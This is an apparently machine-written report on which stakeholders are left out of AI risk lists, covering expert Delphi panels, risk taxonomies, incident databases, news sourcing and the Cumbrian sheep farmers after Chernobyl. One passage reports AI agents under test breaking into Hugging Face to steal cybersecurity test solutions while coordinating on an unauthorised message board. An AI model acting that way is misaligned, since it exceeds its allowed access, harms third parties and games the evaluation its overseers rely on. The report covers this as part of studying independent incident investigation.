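# Missing Stakeholders in AI Risk Identification

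## How AI risks are identified, and what it means for a group to be missing

Risk identification is the step of finding and naming the harms a technology could cause, before anyone rates how likely or severe they are. For artificial intelligence (AI), the result is usually a list of risks. Governments, AI companies and academics publish these lists, and a hospital or bank may keep one for its own software. Groups of AI specialists write most of the general lists, while the public learns about AI failures mainly from the news. Many other people know something about how AI systems go wrong, including people who use the systems, people affected by them, and the lawyers, doctors and engineers who deal with the consequences. Their knowledge can influence a list only if it reaches the people writing it.

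### Risk, harm and incident

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (quoted in Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025). The International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general standard on risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. These definitions can produce different lists of risks. If an error in a hospital's software injures a patient, the injury is a harm under the Act whatever the hospital's objectives. Under the ISO definition, it is the hospital's risk only if patient safety is one of its objectives, or if the injury costs it money or damages its reputation.

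Harm is also distinct from wrongdoing. Douglas and colleagues point out that someone who drives recklessly and hits nobody has done wrong but may have harmed no one. A hospital that ranks its patients with software it never told them about may likewise wrong them, even if they all get the right treatment. A list that includes only injuries would omit that wrong.

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so.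 Psychological harm and damage to a reputation are easier to leave out than harms measured in money lost or people affected, because they mostly cannot be counted.

Identifying a risk is a separate step from rating it and from deciding what to do about it. ISO's companion standard on risk assessment, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *ISO 31000 Blog Series* (2019), describes identification as "finding, recognizing and recording risks". Article 9 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's help site for the law, follows a similar order. Providers of high-risk systems must first identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They then estimate and evaluate those risks, add any that emerge from data on systems already on the market, and adopt measures to address them. The order matters because a risk that nobody identified is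 harder to catch than one rated too low, which is at least on record for somebody to dispute.

### Seven channels

A channel is a route by which a harm, actual or possible, comes to appear in a list or report of risks.

- Expert groups are panels, committees or survey samples whose members, mostly AI specialists, name or rate risks on the strength of what they know about AI or AI policy.
- News media carry accounts of failures and warnings to readers, officials and researchers who would not otherwise hear of them.
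- Incident databases are public collections of AI incidents that their editors fill mainly from news reports, so that a harm no journalist covered seldom gets in.
- User reports are complaints that people who operate a system send to its maker or a regulator, or post in public.
- Investigations are inquiries in which a regulator, auditor, researcher or reporter examines a particular system and publishes the findings.
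- Court cases put a harm on the public record when someone sues and the parties file evidence.
- Sector reporting is the flow of fault reports from hospitals, banks or grid operators to the bodies that supervise their industries.

The channels draw on each other. Reporters cover a lawsuit, a database records the news story, and an expert panel reads the database. Compilers then often sort the risks into a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for instance, collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. It omits any harm that appears in none of those frameworks, however many people have suffered it.

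### Five groups in one hospital

Suppose a hospital installs software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The nurse who enters the symptoms and reads the score is an end user, a person who operates the system directly. The patients are an affected community, because the score affects them whether or not they know it exists. A patients' association that takes up complaints about the software is a civil society organisation, a non-profit body independent of government and business. The legal experts include the lawyer for a patient whom the software ranked too low, the judge who hears the case, and counsel at the data protection regulator. An emergency physician who knows how much heart attack symptoms vary between patients is a sectoral specialist, an expert in the field where the AI is used. The engineer who trained the model and the researcher who writes about AI policy are the most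 likely to sit on an expert panel, but they belong to none of these five groups.

People can belong to more than one group. The nurse also has clinical expertise, and she becomes a patient when she falls ill. But each role gives a different view of the software. When using it, she might notice that it requires a blood pressure reading before it gives a score, and that her colleagues enter a guess on busy nights. A patient who speaks little of the local language might notice that her long account of the pain was recorded as two words. Neither problem would show up in a test of the model's accuracy on clean records.

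Formal methods for finding stakeholders identify some of these people and miss others. Douglas and colleagues describe a case study of AI that designs attachments for surgical robots, in which researchers mapped the whole process and found eight kinds of stakeholder: designers, the fabricators who 3D-print the tool, hospitals, patients, radiologists, regulators, surgeons and surgical colleges. Few people would have thought to include the fabricators. The list omits lawyers and patients' organisations, perhaps because they have no step in the process until something goes wrong.

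### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

We can know who the stakeholders are without knowing what power they have. Douglas and colleagues, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, distinguish three roles people can have towards a risk. The decision-maker controls it, the beneficiary gains from it, and the risk-exposed would suffer if it happened. One person can hold all three roles, as a lone climber does. When different people hold them, one person depends on another, and Douglas and colleagues list four such arrangements, taken from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff.

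| Relationship | Who holds which role | Example in Douglas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | A decides; B benefits and bears the risk | The developer of the surgical AI decides; surgeon and patient gain and are at risk |
| Guarantor | A decides and bears the risk; B benefits | Microsoft promises to pay the legal costs if its AI tools' output infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | A decides and benefits; B bears the risk | The developer gains; the fabricator may have to work from a flawed design |
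| Adjudicatory | A decides; B benefits; C bears the risk | A regulator decides who may gain from a system and who is at risk from it |

Douglas and colleagues use self-driving taxis to show why the distinction matters. A passenger depends on the developer but chose to get in, and the developer answers to that passenger. Pedestrians and other drivers on the same streets made no such choice. They cannot keep the cars away except by campaigning for a ban, and little besides traffic law limits what the developer may decide. Douglas and colleagues call the developer's relationship to these people domination.

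For most of the hospital's patients, the arrangement is paternalist, since they carry the risk of a wrong score and also gain from a faster queue. If the software works badly for one group of patients, that group carries more of the risk and gets less of the gain, and the arrangement begins to look like an externality for them. These patients would have the most to report, but they have no part in deciding what the hospital records. Douglas and colleagues mention in passing that different classes of stakeholder may identify risks that others overlook or disregard.

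### Four ways of being present

A group can be present in a list of risks in at least four ways. The authors can name it as vulnerable, as when the hospital's risk register records that the software may underrate elderly patients. They can consult its members through a survey, an interview or a hearing. Members can supply evidence, such as complaints, records or test results. They can also help decide what goes on the list.

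The elderly patients in that register are present in the first way and missing in the other three. Somebody wrote a sentence about them, probably from accuracy figures broken down by age, and it covers only what such figures can show. If some of them cannot hear their names when the software moves them up the queue, that problem will not appear in the register. A reader who counts how often a document mentions "vulnerable groups" may conclude that those groups took part. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino criticized environmental risk researchers for a similar tendency to treat people as a variable in the analysis and not as legitimate contributors to decisions. He added that they tested techniques for informing the public about risk but did almost no research on how the public might inform officials.

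Asking people for input has limits. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a National Academies workshop held in June 2024. Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan said there that sharing decisions with a community from the start is very different from asking for its input after the key decisions have been made. In her experience, early involvement makes designers more likely to anticipate harms. Gloria Washington of Howard University observed that communities often enter the conversation only after something has hurt them, and then have to spend time and money as a result. These are practitioners' observations, not backed by figures. Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic gave an example in which people contributed without deciding. Members of the public proposed and debated rules for an AI model's behaviour in an online exercise, and the developers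 used the results to write the rules.

In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe participation as a ladder. People first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a real chance to refuse. Only with both can they have agency, which is the capacity to shape the outcome. The researchers also warn of "participation-washing", or consultation that is only for show, and cite a review that found projects trying to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Their evidence comes from 12 interviews with researchers, developers, activists and data workers, recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and researchers' chat groups, so it offers little evidence about people with no prior interest in AI. The ladder's first rung does explain a common failure, in which patients can't report that software ranked them wrongly because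 they don't know it ranked them at all.

The four ways a group can be present in a list of risks do not form a strict ranking. A patient who sues supplies evidence that nobody requested, while researchers can survey thousands of people without giving them a way to name a risk the researchers had not thought of.

### Fiorino's three reasons

Researchers on environmental risk debated who should take part in decisions long before anyone compiled lists of AI risks. *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* (Kiss, 2014) sets out three reasons for including the public, given by Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

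The substantive reason for public participation is that it leads to better findings. Lay judgements of risk can be as sound as those of experts, and sometimes sounder, because people outside a discipline see problems and solutions that its members miss. The instrumental reason is that people are more likely to accept decisions made with participation, which makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The normative reason is that people have a right to a say, and government by technical experts alone is incompatible with democratic ideals. The US National Academies adopted all three reasons in their account of public deliberation. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) describes how evaluators use them as criteria, asking whether participation made a decision more acceptable, more informed or more democratic.

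A consultation can succeed by one standard and fail by another. For example, it may calm a neighbourhood without identifying any new risks. People who have a right to a say also keep that right when they have no new risks to report. The substantive reason for consulting people is that doing so adds real risks to the list that would otherwise be missing. In risk identification, evidence can confirm or undermine this reason more directly than the others.

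### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known evidence for the substantive reason comes from sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland Britain. Officials first said the effects would be negligible. Then samples of Cumbrian lamb measured 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000, and on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. That seemed long enough because a lamb excretes about half of its caesium every 12 days, as Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. A lamb at 1,500 should therefore have fallen to about 750 within a fortnight, provided it ate no more caesium.

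Caesium stays mobile in the acid peat of the uplands, so the grass took it up again and the sheep ate more of it. The scientists had assumed that the soil would lock the caesium away, as lowland clay does. In July the government made the ban indefinite. By Nisbet's figures, the restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock. The last restrictions did not end until June 2012.

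For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the hill farmers at length and found that they had known things the scientists needed. One experiment tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the pasture would clean it up. The scientists fenced sheep into plots with different doses. The farmers told them that hill sheep, used to roaming open fell, would lose condition in a pen and ruin the comparison. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but every hill farmer knew how little of it there was. One said it would be "reduced to a desert in days", which would also affect the next year's breeding.

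The farmers knew about sheep, grass and fences, but the ministry needed ecologists to correct the error about the soil. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had understood the problem and warned the government at the time, but had been passed over in a physics-minded advisory system. Both farmers and ecologists were therefore missing, and including one group would not have made up for the absence of the other. A local environmental group told a parliamentary committee in 1988 that the government's advisers had also left sheep meat out of the emergency radiation levels they issued a month before Chernobyl.

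This is a single case, and Wynne studied it because it went badly. It shows that local knowledge of this kind exists and that experts can fail to ask for it, but not how often asking would help. Farmers later helped take the measurements and discussed alternatives to the controls with officials, which by Nisbet's account restored some of their dignity and their trust in local scientists. But talks in 1997 changed nothing, because farmers or other parties rejected many of the options. The restrictions ended only after experts recalculated the dose to people who eat the lamb, found it very low, and took the result to a workshop with the farmers and then to public consultation.

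### The worry about salience

The main argument against relying on lay judgement is that people name dangers that are vivid, recent or close to home and overlook less striking ones. In *Dealing with Risk*, Margolis (1996) argues that laypeople have to judge complicated trade-offs beyond their normal experience, and that when danger is involved they often discount nuance and rely on all-purpose intuitions such as "better safe than sorry".

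People worry more about a hazardous waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon, a radioactive gas, in their own homes, although radon is the greater risk both to each of them and in total. Fiorino (1989) discusses this example in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis* and argues that people also consider whether the risk is fairly distributed, whether the community can control its source, and whether the institutions in charge deserve trust. *Public participation in hazard management* (1991) reports a similar split between professionals, who judge hazards by expected losses over time, and the public, who judge them by long-term effects, unfair siting and lack of personal control.

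That is a reasonable defence of how laypeople rate risks, but a weaker one of how they identify them, because a concern for fairness will not lead anyone to think of a gas they cannot see or smell. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that emotion, ideology and values also sway scientists, particularly at the limits of their expertise.

For the Cumbrian farmers, the salient danger was Sellafield, the nuclear complex next door, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had kept much of the story secret. Many of them blamed it for the contamination. Government scientists ruled this out. The fallout contained two isotopes of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other, and the ratio between them pointed to fresh fuel from Chernobyl. The farmers replied that the restricted zone formed a crescent around the plant, and one of them had watched steam from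 its cooling towers drift onto the slopes with the highest readings. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including old weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

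## Expert groups: who is chosen and which risks they list

To make an expert list of AI risks, organisers usually define who counts as an expert, recruit people who fit, choose a set of risk categories, ask the experts to rate each one, and combine the answers. Harms and the people who know about them can be left out at any of these steps.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's choices in enough detail to follow each step. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked 272 AI experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts rated risks that were already named and defined in the MIT repository, so most of the identification had happened before anyone joined the panel.

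### How a Delphi study works

The team used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey that the same people answer several times. The method aims to let experts learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, members saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the written reasons, and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 members, 214 completed all three rounds.

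To rate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who expected fraud to do substantial harm, but thought it might be worse, could put 60 points on level 3, 30 on level 4 and 10 on level 5, giving an average severity of 3.5. Experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The researchers then averaged the answers. For questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, they took the median of ratings from 1 to 5.

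A single dissenter barely changes a panel's average. Sixty-six members of the panel rated inequality and unemployment. If one of them, say a union organiser, moved 20 percentage points to "catastrophic", the panel's average for that category would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, and the median might not change at all. The written comments record some dissenting views. One expert rated property rental as far more exposed to false information than the others did, because scams and poor communication between agents and renters are already common there. Other members could read these comments, though in the last round an AI-generated summary appeared above them.

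### Who could join

Saeri and colleagues accepted people who met either of two criteria. The first was at least two years working at an AI research lab, a governance or safety organisation, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or in a university post focused on AI governance or risk. The second was at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk, which could be journal articles, policy documents or widely read preprints. Most of the panel met both criteria, and only three people qualified on their publications alone.

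The team recruited experts in four ways: it emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. Three of the four routes started from people already known in the field. Anyone could fill in the public form, but they had to hear about it and then pass the same screening.

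The researchers know the region of 211 members and the type of employer of 227.

| Region | Members | Employer | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | University | 102 |
| Europe | 76 | Other research organisation | 54 |
| Asia | 17 | Other company | 30 |
| Oceania | 15 | Other organisation | 20 |
| Middle East | 6 | Government | 12 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | Frontier AI company | 9 |
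| Africa | 2 | | |
| Other | 1 | | |

Five of the 211 panel members came from Africa and Latin America, which are home to about a quarter of the world's people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was tilted towards Europe and North America and that 68% of its members were men.

They also write that they recruited from civil society, but the employer table has no row for it. Staff of a digital-rights group could be counted under "other organisation" or "other research organisation", and the published figures do not show how many there were, if any. The paper's authors, many of whom sat on the panel, mostly work at universities, AI policy institutes and consultancies, or describe themselves as independent. But two work for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study, one for another bank and one for a law office. The panel therefore was not closed to people from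 finance or law, at least if they specialised in AI.

### A nurse, a tenants' adviser and a grid engineer

The entry criteria can be tested on three examples of people who deal with AI every week. A nurse has used triage software for six years. A tenants' adviser helps people rejected by landlords' screening software. An engineer at an electricity company checks an AI model's forecasts of the next day's demand.

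None of the three works in the settings that the criteria list. The nurse's incident reports and the adviser's appeal letters are not research on AI governance. The adviser may still have the best chance, since policy documents count and three submissions to a parliamentary inquiry might be enough. The engineer's chances depend on how strictly the organisers read "relevant role". They seem to have accepted people who manage AI risk inside a bank, so two years on her employer's AI risk team might qualify her, though twenty years in the control room probably would not.

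Members rated only the risks in which they said they had expertise, so if all three joined anyway, the nurse might choose "overreliance and unsafe use" and "unequal performance across groups". She would have to estimate how much harm each could do worldwide by 2030, and six years of triage hardly prepares her for that. No rating question would cover what she had seen go wrong. She could describe it in a comment box, but it would not be added to the list of 24 risks.

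Excluding her from this survey may therefore have been reasonable, but treating the results as a complete list of what can go wrong is a problem.

### What the panel found

The panel rated the following five risks most severe, assuming no new efforts to reduce them. The last column shows the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe |
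|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. "Catastrophe" here covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would meet the financial threshold, even if society were flourishing overall.

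The severity scale also affects which risks rank lowest. Level 2, labelled "minor", includes systemic discrimination and severe injuries as long as nobody dies. If triage software delayed treatment and left a dozen patients badly injured, that would count as minor. A scale that has to cover both a hospital error and a pandemic will inevitably rate some serious harms this low, so a low score is a poor measure of how bad a harm is for the people it affects.

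Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may pick vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation seems plausible. The definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, but the scale's ten kinds of harm, which include property damage and loss of privacy, do not include psychological harm.

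The panel rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable groups, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. For responsibility, it gave affected stakeholders only 2 or 3, compared with 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies. This pattern resembles Wolff's negative externality, in which one party decides and benefits while another bears the risk. One expert argued that affected people lack the power to reduce these risks, so holding them responsible would misplace the blame.

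The panel reached this sympathetic conclusion without any criterion for including such people. Its members use AI themselves, and some have probably been harmed by an automated decision, but they disagreed about what ordinary users are like. One wrote that most toxic content comes from users prodding the AI and that they are not "clueless victims". Another cited evidence that Meta's AI had started erotic conversations with minors. Users could have helped establish how often each happens.

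### Ratings for health care, finance and utilities

Experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk. The information and national security sectors were rated most vulnerable. Finance was rated similarly vulnerable to fraud and scams, security weaknesses in AI systems, and system failures. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

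Saeri and colleagues merged some sectors to keep the survey manageable, so utilities have no rating of their own. Electricity companies are grouped with shops, transport and warehouses, and a grid operator can learn little from a single score for that group. Civic organisations are grouped with hotels, restaurants and hair salons, in a sector that the panel rated among the least vulnerable. One expert objected that attacks on civil society can do more harm than attacks on other organisations, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

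The raters qualified through their knowledge of AI risk, so someone who knew about overreliance rated it for hospitals, banks and hotels, whether or not they had worked in any of them. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the MIT AI Risk Repository, says the panel includes risk practitioners from financial services, staff of the Korean and UK AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. It mentions nobody from clinical practice or energy. Some members did know about medicine. One described a formula that overestimates kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. But hospital staff reading the sector ratings would learn only that discrimination is a serious risk in health care, and would have to look in the supplementary comments to find the kidney formula.

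### Where the 24 categories came from

The MIT repository's compilers worked from published frameworks and did not ask people about harms. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced a first version with more than 700 risks after a search that retrieved over 17,000 records. The version that the Delphi study cites has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Peter Slattery, who led the project, said he worried that decision-makers would rely on incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots".

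Combining documents helps when they omit different risks. If one framework omits fraud and another omits pollution, the combined list has both. Combining them cannot add a risk that all of them omit. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 43 sources as scholarly and industry frameworks, and notes that the repository's categories extend an earlier taxonomy from the AI company DeepMind. The search would miss a tenants' association that has 300 letters about screening software but no framework, unless a researcher had already written about such cases. The panel that later rates the categories has probably read much of the same literature, so its agreement is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

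One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study, AI welfare, meaning possible harm to AI systems that might be sentient, did not fit the survey's format. The survey listed only human roles and institutions as actors, and none of its ten kinds of harm applied directly to a machine. The organisers told the experts to adapt the column on human rights. The experts found this difficult and interpreted the question in different ways, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts. They add that the study probably undercounts risks to animals for the same reason.

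Most human harms fit somewhere in the taxonomy. A wrong triage score could go under "lack of capability or robustness" or "unequal performance across groups", but neither category shows how the error happened. If nurses are entering guessed blood pressures, as in the hospital example, the remedy is to let them leave the field blank, and nobody would work that out from the name of either category.

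### Checking the lists against incidents

To see whether experts list the harms that actually occur, Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers describe, the risks in the MIT repository (which they treated as the researchers' view), and the harms in the AI Incident Database, which is drawn from news reports.

To find out which risks developers list, researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A model card is a short document describing what a model does and where it fails. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections said nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the standard template blank. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times. GPT-4o, an AI model, extracted and sorted these mentions and also sorted the 869 incidents in the database.

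| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

(The researchers' figure in the first row is what remains after subtracting the others.)

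The developers' lists are heavily weighted towards problems that developers can see when testing a model, such as biased or faulty output, and rarely mention what people might do with the model. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents, a larger share than all malicious use takes up in developers' lists. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. One developer's closest warning was that a video model "outputs realistic faces". A victim of the scam, or someone in a bank's fraud department, could have said much more about the risk.

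The comparison has weaknesses, some of which make the gap look more certain than it is. The researchers' 17% for malicious use is not far below the 22% of incidents. The units also differ, because a framework may name fraud once while the database adds an incident for every scam that makes the news. The developers' figures include duplicates, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the figures partly measure which paragraphs people copy. The automatic sorting agreed with human judgement in about five cases out of six.

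The incident database is also a biased record of harm, because news outlets are less likely to report slow harms such as declining job quality. Rao and colleagues therefore regard the researchers' interest in these harms as forward-looking rather than misplaced. The large gap for developers is probably real despite these limitations, but the smaller differences may not be.

Rao and colleagues note that all three sources lack the perspectives of end users, affected communities, civil society organisations, legal experts, ethicists, and specialists in fields such as healthcare, finance and energy. They did not test what these people would add. They found that expert lists and news reports differ, which is a reason to look for other sources but not evidence of which ones would help.

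### A list backed by governments

The International AI Safety Report has more official standing than any of these lists. Governments commissioned it at a summit in the UK in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), names 75 contributors in several roles.

The 16 writers came mostly from universities and AI research or policy institutes, with a few from non-profit organisations such as Mozilla. The senior advisers were mainly professors of computer science and related subjects, but included an economist from the International Monetary Fund. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated a separate advisory panel, which included many officials and government scientists. The panel gave the report a much wider geographical spread than the Delphi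 study, with members from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. It widened the range of occupations much less, and no contributor's listed affiliation is a hospital, a trade union or an electricity company.

Bengio acknowledged part of this in a closing note, explaining that the team had restricted input because of the short deadline and had heard from only a "very limited set of civil society organisations". It had left out companies to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited both groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

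Members of the advisory panel saw a near-final draft and could have any remaining objections printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a research funding agency, did so. He objected that the report was too negative in tone, and he called it "a significant omission" to leave out the role of human rights assessments in reducing risks before anyone builds or deploys a system. He also asked for more on the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, from a social as well as a technical perspective.

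The report covered bias, privacy and jobs, so Seoighe's objection was not that it left out rights-related harms. A rights assessment is a procedure for identifying whose rights a planned system could affect, and it may reveal harms that nobody has studied yet. A report that summarises existing research will tend to miss those harms. The objection was published only because a panel member raised it, and the rights organisations that carry out such assessments had no seat on the panel.

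### The case for specialists

There is a serious argument for restricting panels to specialists. Saeri and colleagues chose people who work on AI risk because telling 24 technical categories apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. Laypeople also tend to overlook dangers they cannot see, such as radon. Some AI risks have no victims yet, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but has not been used, so there are no patient complaints or court cases to learn from. Identifying these risks requires testing the model, which takes skill and access.

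Even after an incident, outsiders may see very little of what happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that they did so to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days there studying how the agents had behaved and reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

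Hugging Face's staff could notice a break-in and describe the damage, but they could hardly have learned on their own how the agents had coordinated. That detail matters for the list of risks because "an AI system attacks a company" and "AI agents organise an attack among themselves" call for different precautions, and only people with access to the agents' records could identify the second.

This is a strong reason to have specialists on a panel, but a weaker one for excluding everyone else, because the skills used to find the message board would not reveal that a triage form forces nurses to guess. Specialists also have biases. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They suggest that future studies could weight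 their samples to better represent different stakeholder groups.

Specialists can also lack access. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

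## News media: who is quoted and which risks are covered

The nurse whose triage software forces her to guess blood pressures would not qualify for an expert panel, but she could talk to a reporter. Newspapers have no entry criteria for the people they quote, and officials, researchers and the editors of incident databases read the news. However, a complaint like hers can drop out at any of several steps before it appears in print.

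### From event to story

Most reporters cover a beat, which is a subject such as health, crime or business. For *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*, Betts interviewed eight New Zealand journalists who had written about high-risk uses of AI. AI mostly came up while they were covering their usual beats, and most of them reported on it much as they reported on anything else. A health reporter might therefore cover a hospital's triage software, but she would probably ask about waiting times and cost rather than what happens when a nurse has no reading to enter into it.

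The reporter also has to hear about the software, and much of what reporters hear comes from the organisations they write about. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, says that companies constantly generate coverage by releasing new models and products, but that follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and what effects it had is missing. The nurse sees her colleagues guessing on busy nights, perhaps months after the launch, when reporters have often moved on. Local journalists interviewed for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) mostly gathered their data from public reports, government sources, institutional databases and press releases. They also valued personal contacts who could give them supporting data or sensitive information,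 and a nurse who trusted a local reporter could be such a contact.

The reporter needs records to check the nurse's account. Betts found that journalists had to file official information requests to get government data on AI, and that private companies had no duty to disclose anything. Academics were more forthcoming. They explained the technology, suggested angles and sometimes prompted a story. Most of the journalists distrusted other sources but still sometimes published weak figures. One reported a company's claim that its model was 92% accurate and told Betts, "I had no reason not to believe them." Another learned only after publication that the test of a government model had used a very small sample.

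Deadlines affect whom reporters call. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 factsheet from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, British technology journalists said they tend to go back to people who have given them quick, usable quotes before. One said that once broadcasters find somebody who speaks well, they may stick with that person for too long. Some reporters also reuse quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so one appearance in the news often leads to several more. These habits can leave out people who have never spoken to the press, such as a nurse whose employer may not want her to.

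If she does get into the story, the reporter will probably shorten what she said. Betts coded 246 New Zealand articles from 2025 and sorted their references to risks by how much they explained. Journalists named a risk without defining it in 42.6% of references, defined it without explaining how it arises in 28.7%, and described the mechanism in the remaining 28.7%. A sentence such as "staff have concerns about the software's accuracy" would belong to the first group. It would record the hospital's problem, but anyone compiling a list of risks from it would learn nothing about the blood pressure field.

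Reporters who use AI for research may never see some sources. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) explains that the AI system may not find a source, may be unable to open it, or may leave its contents out of the answer. The paper illustrates the problem with four research tasks given to three current AI systems in October 2026, which is too few tasks to show how often it happens.

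### Whom journalists quote

*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines who is quoted in the German press about text-generating AI. The study covers 905 articles that ten newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. These articles quoted 1,247 speakers on the technology, with each person counted once per article. Business and science each accounted for 30% of the speakers, politicians and officials for 12%, and education and culture for about 6% each.

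This is more balanced than critics of AI journalism had expected, but the balance shifts when speakers are grouped by expertise. Lüders and colleagues credited 730 of the speakers with some kind of AI expertise. The largest group was the 301 who could build AI systems, most of whom worked for AI or software companies. Only 150 studied how the technology works. A further 182 offered ethical judgements about it, 21 of them for non-profit organisations. Ramona Pop of VZBV, a German consumer organisation, appeared in this role four times, while Elon Musk appeared 33 times in the sample and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, 32 times.

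Most speakers without AI expertise were either politicians or "users and sufferers", Lüders and colleagues' term for people who use AI in everyday life or suffer its consequences. In most months, journalists quoted users and sufferers more often than any single type of expert. The German press therefore seems to have given plenty of space to two groups that expert panels leave out.

But many of these people were probably not ordinary consumers. Lüders and colleagues looked more closely at July to September 2023 and found that 32 of the businesspeople quoted, just over half, counted as users or sufferers. The definition would fit an advertising agency owner who says that ChatGPT saves her staff two hours a day and a teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot, though they know about very different risks. The label also covers both people who chose to use AI and people who did not, such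 as a translator who lost work to it. Two coders did not agree closely enough on how to classify speakers to support firm conclusions. The study also left out articles that dealt only with medical or industrial AI, so it cannot show how often health reporters quote nurses.

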